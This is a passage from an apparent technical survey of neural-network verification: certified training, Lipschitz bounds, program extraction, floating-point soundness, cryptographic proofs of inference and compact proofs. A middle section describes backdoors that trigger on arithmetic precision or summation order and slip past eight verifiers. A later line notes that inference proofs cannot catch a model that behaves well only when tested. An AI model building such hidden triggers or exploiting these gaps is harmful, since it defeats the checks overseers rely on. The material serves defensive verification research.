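Intervals have the opposite fault of restricting the network too much. On CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs, a network trained only on interval bounds at ε = 2/255 classifies just 67 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. Recent methods therefore mix in attacks. An attack searches for a real image within ε that the network handles badly, so its loss can only underestimate the worst case, while the loss from the bounds can only overestimate it. If an attack on the example above gets the right score's lead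 down to 0.4, the true worst-case loss lies between 0.51 and 0.97. The training then minimises

(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × loss from the bounds.

Melis and colleagues tried values of α from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs. Lowering α raised ordinary accuracy. The share of images they could certify also rose at first, then fell steeply as α got smaller. The mixed loss is not a true bound, so a low value doesn't prove that the network meets its specification, but this does no harm because a verifier checks the finished network.

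Melis and colleagues also train the network (the "student") to imitate a "teacher" trained only against attacks, as does De Palma (2026) in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. De Palma's comparison of the two networks shows that a network can resist attacks without being easy to verify. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher withstood a standard set of attacks on 73 per cent of test images and the student on 71 per cent. But a verifier given up to ten minutes per image certified 64 per cent of the first 500 images for the student and only 1 per cent for the teacher.

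### The price in accuracy

The table compares certified training with training only against attacks. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. The last row comes from De Palma and the others from Melis and colleagues.

| Images | ε | Ordinary accuracy, attacks only | Ordinary accuracy, certified training | Certified accuracy |
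|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.7 | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.8 | 40.1 | 28.2 |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 40.3 | 28.6 | 14.1 |

Training a network to be easier to verify lowers its accuracy slightly on handwritten digits and much more on photographs. Networks trained purely for accuracy classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training for provable protection against changes of two brightness levels lowers that figure by more than ten percentage points, and the guarantee still covers only two images in three.

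Progress has also been uneven across perturbation sizes. Adding attacks and teachers to interval-based training has raised certified accuracy from 56 to 65 per cent at 2/255, but only from 35.3 to 35.8 per cent at 8/255. SortNet, a specialised architecture that limits how fast its output can change, reaches 40.4 per cent at 8/255.

None of this requires understanding the weights, but the engineers must have an exact specification before training begins. The resulting network is also easy to verify only for properties like the one they trained it on.

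### Limiting how fast the output can change

A function F is L-Lipschitz if, for all inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖,

where the bars stand for Euclidean length. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how a known L turns a single run of a classifier into a proof of robustness. Let m be the winning score minus the runner-up's. If we move the input by δ, the list of scores changes by a vector of length at most L·‖δ‖. The gap between the winner and any other class changes by the difference between two entries of that vector, which is at most √2 times its length. So the class cannot change as long as

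‖δ‖ < m / (√2·L).

For example, with m = 0.5 and L = 1, the network is provably robust within a distance of 0.35. The proof involves no search or splitting into cases.

The hard part is getting a small L. An upper bound for the whole network is the product of its layers' constants. ReLU has a constant of 1, and the constant of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The layer that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) stretches vectors by √2, so dividing its weights by √2 gives a constant of 1. A stack of 20 of these rescaled layers, without ReLUs, has a bound of exactly 1, whereas interval bounds on the same stack are 1,024 times too wide.

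The rescaled matrix is orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every vector. Engineers can compute each weight matrix from a formula that only yields orthogonal matrices, or take training steps that keep the matrices orthogonal. Adding a penalty to the loss is simpler but only makes the matrices approximately orthogonal, so the limit on L is no longer guaranteed.

A large margin guarantees little unless the network's Lipschitz constant L is known. Brau and colleagues measured how the margin changes around one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary network, it fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network's answer was guaranteed not to change up to a distance of about 0.24.

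*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales this approach to 2 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as VGG16. The largest network classifies 57.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly and has certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 classifies 41.0 per cent correctly and has certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent. Certified accuracy was still rising with model size.

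These figures are not comparable with those in the table, which are for changes of up to ε in every pixel value. At the usual ImageNet resolution, a radius of 36/255 allows a single pixel value to change by 36 brightness levels, or every value to change by less than a tenth of a level.

LipNeXt is strong evidence that proofs about large networks can be feasible without an explanation of what their weights or neurons do. But its proofs cover only local robustness, and its architecture doesn't include attention.

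Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant because it multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, so its slope can grow without limit, as the slope of x² does. Modified versions of attention do have a constant, and Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, used one in a language model with 145 million parameters. With a Lipschitz bound below 10, the model reached 21 per cent accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. They could match the ordinary model only by letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, which makes the certified radius effectively zero.

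That bound probably reflects the method more than the model. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no internal value in the model exceeded 160, which suggests its real behaviour is far from the worst case. Tighter bounds might therefore help, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the standard kind for images.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues study text classifiers and measure distance by the number of edits to the text. This is a more promising direction for language than small changes to embeddings, because the texts within two edits of an input include other real texts.

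### Outputs that cannot break the rule

Some properties follow directly from a network's design. For example, a lender may want a guarantee that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. If a ReLU network has no negative weights, raising an input cannot lower the output of any neuron in the first layer, and therefore cannot lower any in later layers, including the network's output. This proves that such a network is monotonic for all inputs, whatever its size.

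Forbidding negative weights is a stricter rule than is needed to ensure that the output never falls when an input rises. The network f from the first section has this property, since it returns the larger of its two inputs, but the rule would exclude it because it has negative weights.

Other designs add a final layer that corrects the output. Suppose the output y, a list of numbers, must satisfy a·y ≤ b, where a and b can depend on the input. The layer takes the raw output r and returns

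y = r − a·max(0, a·r − b)/(a·a).

Multiplying both sides by a gives

a·y = a·r − max(0, a·r − b),

which equals a·r if that is at most b, and b otherwise. The constraint therefore holds whatever the weights are. The layer is also present during training, so the rest of the network can adapt to it.

Researchers have extended the idea in several directions:

- HardNet handles several linear constraints with one formula. According to *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025), it needs constraints that some output can satisfy for every input, and no more constraints than outputs.
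- *Pinet* (2025) projects the output onto a convex set, such as a ball or a box.
- Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, allow any number of linear constraints and apply them to transformers as well as simpler networks.
- Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, handle nonlinear constraints by repeated correction. Under certain conditions the remaining violation can be as small as the user likes.

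In the Vehicle example, the car stays on the road if the network's output is always within 1.25 of p_before − 2·p_now. A final layer could force the output to within 1.2 of that value. The engineers would then not have to verify the network, but they would still need to prove that this bound keeps the car on the road despite the wind.

Such a layer needs a formula that defines which outputs are acceptable, so it works for the car example but not for pedestrians or honesty, which have no such formula. For a language model, software can block every token that would break a required format, which guarantees valid syntax but not true statements.

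### Replacing the network with code

Another option is to use training only to discover an algorithm, then write the algorithm out as a program and verify that. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that gets every test answer right.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that behaves the same way, and round any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
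3. Record the network's internal state over many runs and look for clusters that could represent bits or integers.
4. Tabulate how the state changes at each step, find a short formula that fits the table, and print it as Python.

When the task was to add two binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current digit of the answer and the carry. The extracted program uses the addition method taught in schools, but in binary. It adds the two digits and the carry, writes down the last digit of the result, and carries a 1 if at least two of the three were 1.

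MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had dropped any task that the networks failed to learn perfectly, so extraction failed on the other 30. In some cases, such as computing the difference between two absolute values, the network's internal states were too noisy for a clean table. In others, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network stored information as continuous quantities that do not form clusters. MIPS solved addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8, so a small change to a task can make it fail.

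They then translated the adder into Dafny, a language with built-in support for proofs, and proved it correct for all 10-bit numbers. The proof covers only the program, so anyone who wants its guarantee can run the program instead of the network. Anyone who wants to keep using the network would also have to prove that it always agrees with the program. For 10-bit numbers, they could do this by running both on all 1,048,576 possible pairs, but larger inputs have too many pairs to test.

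### Programs from transformers

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) extract programs only from transformers they designed for the purpose. Their Discrete Transformer stores separate named numbers instead of one large vector. Each attention head copies a number from a single position, and each small MLP usually combines only two numbers. Training starts with soft choices about which numbers to use and gradually makes them definite. An algorithm then tests whether each head follows a simple rule, such as "copy the previous number", and searches for a formula that matches each MLP.

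The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. On one physics task, they were only 2 per cent accurate. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot do. Zhang and colleagues accept that their approach lacks some of a normal transformer's abilities, and they tested only small models.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) contains a more general theorem for standard transformers. RASP is a small programming language built from operations that transformers can carry out. If the normalisation steps in a GPT-2-style model behave exactly like linear operations, a computer can use the model's weights to derive an equivalent program in a variant of RASP. However, the program can be exponentially larger than the model, so it is no easier to verify until someone simplifies it.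 To make verification easier, the code must be short as well as exact, which depends on the network having learned something with a short description.

AI agents can now avoid this problem by writing the weights directly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), models designed strategies for simple video games and converted them into network weights without any training. The two networks that played well used only 4 and 6 per cent of their weights. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, translated a network that plays Breakout back into Python code, which matched the network in every game state. This worked because the network had started out as a program, so it is not evidence that trained networks can be translated as easily.

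### Language models with few weights

A less drastic approach is to train language models with most of their weights fixed at zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so its role should be easier to work out. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in such models than in ordinary models with similar training loss. Deleting only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

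*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights. People could describe and check the role of a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models keep only some of the language ability of ordinary ones. The 16-fold figure does not reflect this loss, because it comes from comparing models that perform about equally well.

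Sparsity reduces the work of interpreting the model but does not remove the need for it, as certified training and Lipschitz limits do. The evidence for these circuits comes from experiments on sampled inputs, and a proof would also have to bound the effect of everything the circuit leaves out. Sparse weights may help with that because each neuron adds up fewer terms, so the gap between upper and lower bounds has less room to grow, but attention would remain as hard to bound as before.

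Nearly all of these methods require control over how the model is built, so they offer little to someone who wants to prove something about an existing model. One possible way round this, from the work on weight-sparse transformers, is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values at each layer. A theorem about the sparse model would apply to the existing model only if someone could also bound the error in the bridges.

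## Does the proof cover the program that runs?

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers. The program that actually runs uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The two usually give almost the same outputs, but a property that holds for the real-number network can fail for the program.

### The order of additions

If a computer keeps only three significant digits and works out 1000 + 4 − 1000 from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000 and ends up with 0. If it works out 1000 − 1000 + 4 instead, it gets 4.

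Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) leaves it unchanged, and 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0. In the 64-bit format, which keeps 53 binary digits, the same calculation gives 1.

A neuron may have to add up thousands of products. Graphics processors split such sums into parts that they add in parallel. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs the program handles at once), and it can change from one run to the next. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number network, from practical soundness, which covers every output the deployed program could produce.

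The difference is often harmless. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes the output of the small network g by a few millionths on its square, and the proof that g stays within 1 of the larger input leaves a margin of 0.147. Rounding is more of a risk in large language models, which usually run in 16-bit formats. Rounding to bfloat16, one of these formats, can change a number by up to 0.4 per cent each time.

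### Networks that pass verification and then fail

Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can invalidate a robustness proof for an ordinary trained network. They searched for inputs where a complete verifier had reported robustness but the running network could still be fooled. They also constructed a network for which an incomplete verifier gave a wrong result. According to Szász and colleagues, the attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

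Szász and colleagues went further and hid a backdoor that depends on the machine's arithmetic. They added a "detector" neuron to a classifier of handwritten digits. One version computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, so its output shows whether the program is using 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. That output controls extra neurons that change the predicted class. The classifier got 98.11 per cent of test images right at one precision and 0.11 per cent at the other.

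Other detectors respond to the order of additions. The one that is hardest to catch adds 512 ones, then a huge number ω, then −ω. Adding from left to right gives 512. If ω comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, a standard library, a network with a detector that is easier to catch had an accuracy of 0.11 per cent when it handled one image at a time and 98.11 per cent when it handled ten.

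Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN and MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming. All eight missed the precision backdoor and the hardest order backdoor. All eight caught the easiest order backdoor, and four caught the intermediate one, which the researchers attribute to luck. The hardest order backdoor never activated in the eight environments they tried, so the failure to detect it is a gap in the guarantee, not an observed misclassification.

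These networks were deliberately built to fail, so the results do not show that ordinary training is likely to produce such failures. The results matter most when a company verifies weights it got from someone else. Ordinary networks also have a smaller version of the problem. Szász and colleagues cite work in which changing the order of operations alone turned an input into an adversarial one.

### Quantised and exported networks

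Developers often quantise a network, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory and time, which changes the function it computes. If we round every weight in g to one decimal place, g(10, 10) falls from 9.994 to 9.1. The original never errs by more than 0.86 on the square, but the rounded version does. The straightforward solution is to verify the quantised network, or to allow for the rounding error in the weights, as NNV can.

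Errors can also enter when software converts a network into the file that the verifier reads. The usual format is ONNX, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that it has no formally defined meaning. Its documentation describes convolution, the main operation in many image networks, in a single sentence. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of small mistakes that leave a network looking normal. Software may add a bias along the wrong axis of a table of numbers, or a faulty mask may let a language model use tokens that come later in the text. A proof about a file with such a mistake can be correct but apply to the wrong network.

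### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers compute in floating point as well, and their rounding can produce a false proof. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that exploits numerical errors in the mixed-integer solvers some verifiers use. When Szász and colleagues tested their set of tools on it, MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly missed its backdoor, while the 64-bit version of β-CROWN and the plain bound-propagation tools detected it.

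Careful bound propagation avoids this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the resulting range always contains the exact real-number output. Szász and colleagues prove that the range also contains the deployed program's output if the program always adds in one fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules, but this guarantee doesn't hold when the order is unknown.

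They offer no practically sound verifier and suspect that finding the order with the largest or smallest result is NP-hard. But a sound verifier does not need the exact extremes. A standard result from numerical analysis limits the error of a sum of n terms, in any order, to about

(n − 1)·u·(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ this comes to about 4, so the bound allows anything from −3 to 5, including the troublesome 0. A verifier could add this margin at every neuron. The cost is looser bounds, which would grow from layer to layer as interval bounds do, and the method still assumes that the hardware rounds each addition as specified.

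A different remedy is to make the verifier produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much smaller program can check. Finding a proof may take a long search, while checking it takes only simple arithmetic. In the earlier β-CROWN example, with y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, the verifier had to search for the multipliers ½ and ½. A checker only has to confirm that

x₁ − ½y₁ − ½y₂ = 0,

and it can do so with exact fractions. For a branch-and-bound proof, it also has to confirm that the cases cover every input. Bugs in the search then no longer matter, because a bad certificate fails the check. We still have to trust the checker and its description of the network.

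### TorchLean

George and colleagues present TorchLean, a system designed to make that description explicit. It uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel checks every proof. In TorchLean, a network is a graph of basic operations, each with an exact mathematical definition. Users can run the same graph on real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals, so the network they verify has the same definition as the one they run.

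George and colleagues prove several general facts in Lean:

- Interval bounds on a supported graph always contain its true output.
- Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the slopes for training, gives the correct derivative if each operation's own rule is correct.
- Their bit-by-bit model of basic 32-bit arithmetic matches the rule "compute exactly, then round", as long as no value overflows or becomes undefined.

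TorchLean can also check certificates from outside tools. A certificate in the α,β-CROWN style contains a range for each neuron, the linear bounds, the chosen slopes and, where needed, the assumed on and off states. The checker recomputes the steps and accepts the certificate only if the results match it.

The verified examples are small. The checker certified that a linear classifier of 8-by-8-pixel digits was robust at ε = 0.02 on 318 of 360 test images, taking an average of 0.03 milliseconds per image. TorchLean's own version of CROWN proved 6 of 30 problems for a larger digit classifier, while an outside α-CROWN program found bounds good enough for 13. Precise arithmetic is also slow. One stage of training a controller took about 1,212 seconds with the bit-by-bit model, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

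Much remains outside the proofs. Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers are opaque to the kernel, and the run on those 30 problems used them for speed. Some bounds on functions such as the exponential come from an outside library, which users have to trust unless they check the bounds separately. Fast execution relies on CUDA, Nvidia's system for running code on its graphics processors, and LeanDojo's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries* acknowledges that Lean does not inspect the compiled code. George and colleagues test whether that code agrees with the definitions but have not proved that it does.

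TorchLean can run small GPT-style models and contains a proof that FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, matches the ordinary formula. The proof covers only the mathematical definitions, so a compiled version can still add numbers in a different order. No theorem in TorchLean describes how a large language model behaves.

### How a proof of inference works

A customer also needs to know that the company runs the weights the theorem is about. Qu, Sun and colleagues warn in *zkGPT* that a company might run a smaller, cheaper model instead. A cryptographic proof of inference can show that the company used the weights in the theorem.

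*Sable*, a system that Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes in detail, shows how such a proof works:

1. The provider commits to the weights by publishing a short value computed from them with a hash function. Nobody can feasibly find other weights that give the same value.
2. The provider runs the model, commits to all the intermediate values, and shows that they satisfy a long list of equations. To prove that 1,000 divided by 16 and rounded down is 62, for example, it supplies a remainder of 8. The equations then require 1000 = 16 × 62 + 8, with a remainder between 0 and 15. For functions such as the exponential, the proof shows that each input and output appear together in a fixed table.
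3. Random challenges combine these equations into far fewer checks. The provider derives the challenges by hashing what it has already committed to, so it cannot choose them, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

A simple test for matrix products shows why random checks save work. To check a claim that C = AB, we pick a random vector r and test whether Cr = A(Br). A wrong C almost always fails. For matrices of 5,120 by 5,120, the width of the main model in Solberg's tests, the test takes about 79 million multiplications, compared with 134 billion to compute the product in the usual way. *Sable* uses a related protocol called sumcheck, in which the provider also does most of this remaining work and the verifier never needs the full matrices.

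For speed, *Sable* does its arithmetic modulo a prime p of about 2.1 billion, which creates a loophole. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 × 3 equals 2, so a cheat could pass off 2 as the product. Solberg closes the loophole by proving limits on every intermediate value. These keep both sides of each equation below p, so sides that are equal modulo p are also equal in ordinary arithmetic.

### Integers instead of floating point

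These equations need exact numbers, so the dependence on the order of additions is a problem here too. Solberg says that floating-point inference is not strictly a function of its inputs, because the results change with the software and the batch. *Sable* therefore replaces the model with an integer version, in which additions give the same total in any order and every rounding step has one correct answer.

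The integer version is a slightly different model from the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the integer version's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions in a sample of Wikipedia text. The integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics.

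FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, takes the same approach. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's top choice at every position. A provider who wants exact proofs therefore has to serve the integer version.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this. The provider runs its normal floating-point software, records the intermediate values, and later proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct to within a rounding tolerance. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. With the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times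 as much proving work. The method is meant to catch providers that swap in a cheaper model wholesale, and would not detect small, targeted changes.

### Proving times

Proving inference has become much faster. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on the same model, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. The model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, which helps.

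The figure for zkLLM, a system from 2024, comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the figure for GPT-2 Large comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). The hardware and input lengths differ, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| System | What it proved | Hardware | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU | About 22 seconds |
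| The system in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 32 CPU threads | 526 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | GPU | 388 seconds |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One GPU | 92.5 seconds |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | One GPU | 398 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | One GPU | About 9 seconds per request, in batches of 24 |

Proving still takes far more computation than running the model. *Sable* takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 72 to 94 times the processor time of a widely used serving program. Checking a proof takes less computation. A FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 21 seconds to check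 on a single CPU thread. A *Sable* proof for Qwen2.5-32B at 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check.

The two systems also prove different things. *Sable* covers the whole reply, including the random choice of each token and the point where the reply ends. But its proofs leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the model, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but handles at most 1,024 tokens and does not cover random sampling. By default, each of its proofs checks a single token, but an optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard.

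Methods that need less computing power check less of the model's computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends proofs of sampled layers to a model with 70 billion parameters, though its prototype does not hide the weights. The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* reveals the values along a path through the network. A customer can check them in 12 milliseconds, but one such check leaves most of the computation unexamined.

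As with neural network verifiers, a proof about cryptographic software may not cover the program that runs. The FlashProve team proved in Lean that its protocol is sound, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean that accepts only statements the theorem covers. Everyday users would run a faster C++ verifier that has no such proof. The two verifiers agreed on every test, but the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the code all match, according to Help Net Security.

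### Joining the two kinds of proof

Suppose a verifier has proved that ψ(F(x)) holds for every x in X, and the company proves that y = F(x) for a customer's input x. If x is in X, the customer knows that ψ(y) holds and that y came from the verified model. This works only if both proofs are about the same function F. A theorem about the original real-number network does not automatically apply to *Sable*'s integer version. A verifier would have to analyse the integer version, for example by treating each rounding to the nearest integer as an error of at most half a unit. The order of additions would then no longer matter.

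The customer also needs the right commitment. Solberg warns that it must never come only from the server, which could commit to any model. The customer must also see the full input, including any instructions the company adds before the question, because these can change the answer without changing the weights.

A proof of inference cannot show that a model's behaviour meets a specification, and nobody has proved this for language models on realistic prompts. For now, therefore, the main safety use of a proof of inference is to support testing. As *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) explains, it would let an auditor confirm that the model in service is the one that outside evaluators examined. It would not help with a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because the weights are the same in testing and in service, so the proof would still be valid.

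## How does understanding the weights shorten a proof?

Anyone can prove how well a network performs on a finite set of inputs by running it on all of them. This brute-force proof gives an exact answer and requires no understanding of the weights. But each extra input token multiplies the number of runs by the vocabulary size, so the reason to understand the weights is to reduce the computation a proof requires.

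A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once. It sorts them into groups and finds a bound for each group that holds for every input in it. Such a bound ignores some of the differences between the inputs, so the proof has to assume the worst case for those differences. If they hardly affect the output, the bound stays close to the true value, but if they matter a lot, it may be useless. Gross and colleagues argue that choosing which differences to ignore requires knowing how the network computes its answers.

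Lead author Jason Gross and his colleagues judge a compact proof by how much computation it takes to check and how close its guarantee comes to the true accuracy. They don't count the time people spend studying the network. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a 2025 podcast interview, Gross told Filan about a baseline that needs no insight and that a compact proof has to beat. If a network is always right, we can run it on half of the inputs, count the rest as failures, and guarantee 50 per cent accuracy with half the computation needed to run them all.

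### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, differing only in their random seeds, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to run them all. On average, the models get 99.92 per cent of them right.

Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, so a short formula describes almost everything it does. For the inputs t₁, t₂, t₃ and t₄, the score of a possible answer w is

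score(w) = a₁·OV(t₁, w) + a₂·OV(t₂, w) + a₃·OV(t₃, w) + a₄·OV(t₄, w) + D(t₄, w),

where the attention weight aᵢ is proportional to e^QK(t₄, tᵢ) and the four weights add up to 1. The model's prediction is the answer with the highest score.

QK, OV and D are 64-by-64 tables that anyone can calculate from the weights. The QK table determines how much attention each number gets. The OV table gives the amount each number adds to each answer's score when the head attends to it. The D table covers the direct path, which skips the attention head and depends only on the last number. The formula leaves out some small corrections for the order of the numbers.

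By examining these tables, Gross and colleagues worked out that the models attend mostly to the largest number and copy it:

- In the QK table, the score rises by about 1.24 whenever a number goes up by 1, whatever the last number is. A number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.
- In the OV table, each number adds most to its own score, by an average margin of about 22. This fails for some numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.
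- The entries of D are small, at about 2.5 on average. The effect of order on attention is also small, and removing it changes the average accuracy from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

For the input (50, 49, 48, 10), the number 50 gets 73 per cent of the attention, 49 gets 21 per cent and 48 gets 6 per cent. With a typical copying margin of 22, the answer 50 scores higher than 49 by about 22 × (0.73 − 0.21), or 11 points. The direct path is usually too weak to reverse that lead.

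### Assuming the worst about the rest

This account makes it plausible that the models work, but it does not prove anything about the 16.8 million inputs. Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is essentially the number of operations the program performs. A wrong explanation of how the model works can make the guaranteed accuracy low, but it cannot make the guarantee false.

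Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation. They substitute zeros or average values for the parts of the model that should be unimportant if the explanation is right, then check whether the model still works. A proof requires a pessimal ablation, in which the unexplained parts take whatever values would hurt performance most.

The small network g from the first section shows the difference. On the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 10, its first neuron adds between 0 and 1.272 to the output. If we treat that neuron as noise, allowing it any value in this range regardless of the inputs, we can prove that g stays within 1.35 of the larger input. The tightest possible bound is 0.853. The proof is valid but loose because it lets the neuron add its maximum at points where it actually adds almost nothing.

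### From 16.8 million inputs to 180,000 cases

The first big saving comes from the way attention combines numbers. Let m be the largest number in the input. The model is right if every wrong answer w scores less than m. Multiplying the difference between their scores by the total that normalises the attention weights gives the condition

e^QK(t₄, t₁)·d(t₁) + … + e^QK(t₄, t₄)·d(t₄) < 0,

where d(t) = OV(t, w) − OV(t, m) + D(t₄, w) − D(t₄, m).

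Once we fix m, w and the last number, each position adds its own term to the sum, and that term depends only on the number in that position. In the input (3, 17, 40, 9), if we replace whichever of 3 and 17 contributes the smaller term with a copy of the other, the sum cannot decrease. So if the model outputs 40 on both (3, 3, 40, 9) and (17, 17, 40, 9), it must also output 40 on (3, 17, 40, 9).

It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most one number besides the largest and the last. The proof also assumes the worst possible order of the numbers. That leaves about 180,000 cases, each of which takes around 200 operations because the program calculates the tables only once. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, compared with 2⁴⁷ for brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy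 of 95.3 per cent. With the same number of operations, brute force could check only four inputs and would guarantee an accuracy of 0.00002 per cent.

The saving in computation grows with the length of the input. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent.

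### Cheaper proofs and looser guarantees

A cubic proof would still take a lot of computation for a language model. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has about 130 trillion possible triples but only 2.5 billion pairs. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for sub-cubic proofs, which don't go through all the triples. For these, they needed a detailed account of the mechanism.

A number that is 5 below the largest gets about 1/480 as much attention as the largest, so the OV table's effect on it hardly matters. The proof can group all sufficiently small numbers and assume the worst OV entries among them. It can also replace the direct path for each last number with the worst direct path for any last number. Each step removes one variable from a calculation, but the separate worst cases may be unable to occur together, as with interval bounds.

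The "mean+diff" trick recovers some of this loss. Suppose we want the minimum of F(x, y) + G(y, z) but can check only two variables at a time. The obvious method is to add the minimum of F to the minimum of G. Take F = y and G = z − y, where y runs from 0 to 10 and z is 0 or 1. The sum is always z, so its true minimum is 0. But the minimum of F is 0 and the minimum of G is −10, so the method gives a bound of −10. The bound is too low because F reaches its minimum at y = 0 and G reaches its minimum at y = 10.

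The trick is to average G over z, which gives ½ − y, and move that average across to F:

1. F plus the average is y + ½ − y = ½ for every y.
2. G minus the average is z − ½, which is never less than −½.
3. Adding the two gives a bound of 0, which is exact.

This works well when G depends strongly on y and only slightly on z. Interpreting the weights shows where this holds in the model.

Another trick for the direct path uses the fact that adding the same amount to every answer's score does not change which answer scores highest, so the proof only needs to bound how much the entries within a row differ. The largest difference within a row of a matrix product AB is at most a weighted sum of the largest differences within each row of B, where the weights are the absolute values of the entries in that row of A. This bound can be computed without multiplying the matrices. The guarantee was 63.3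 per cent with this trick, compared with 0.0003 per cent with a standard method for bounding the error of a simplified direct path.

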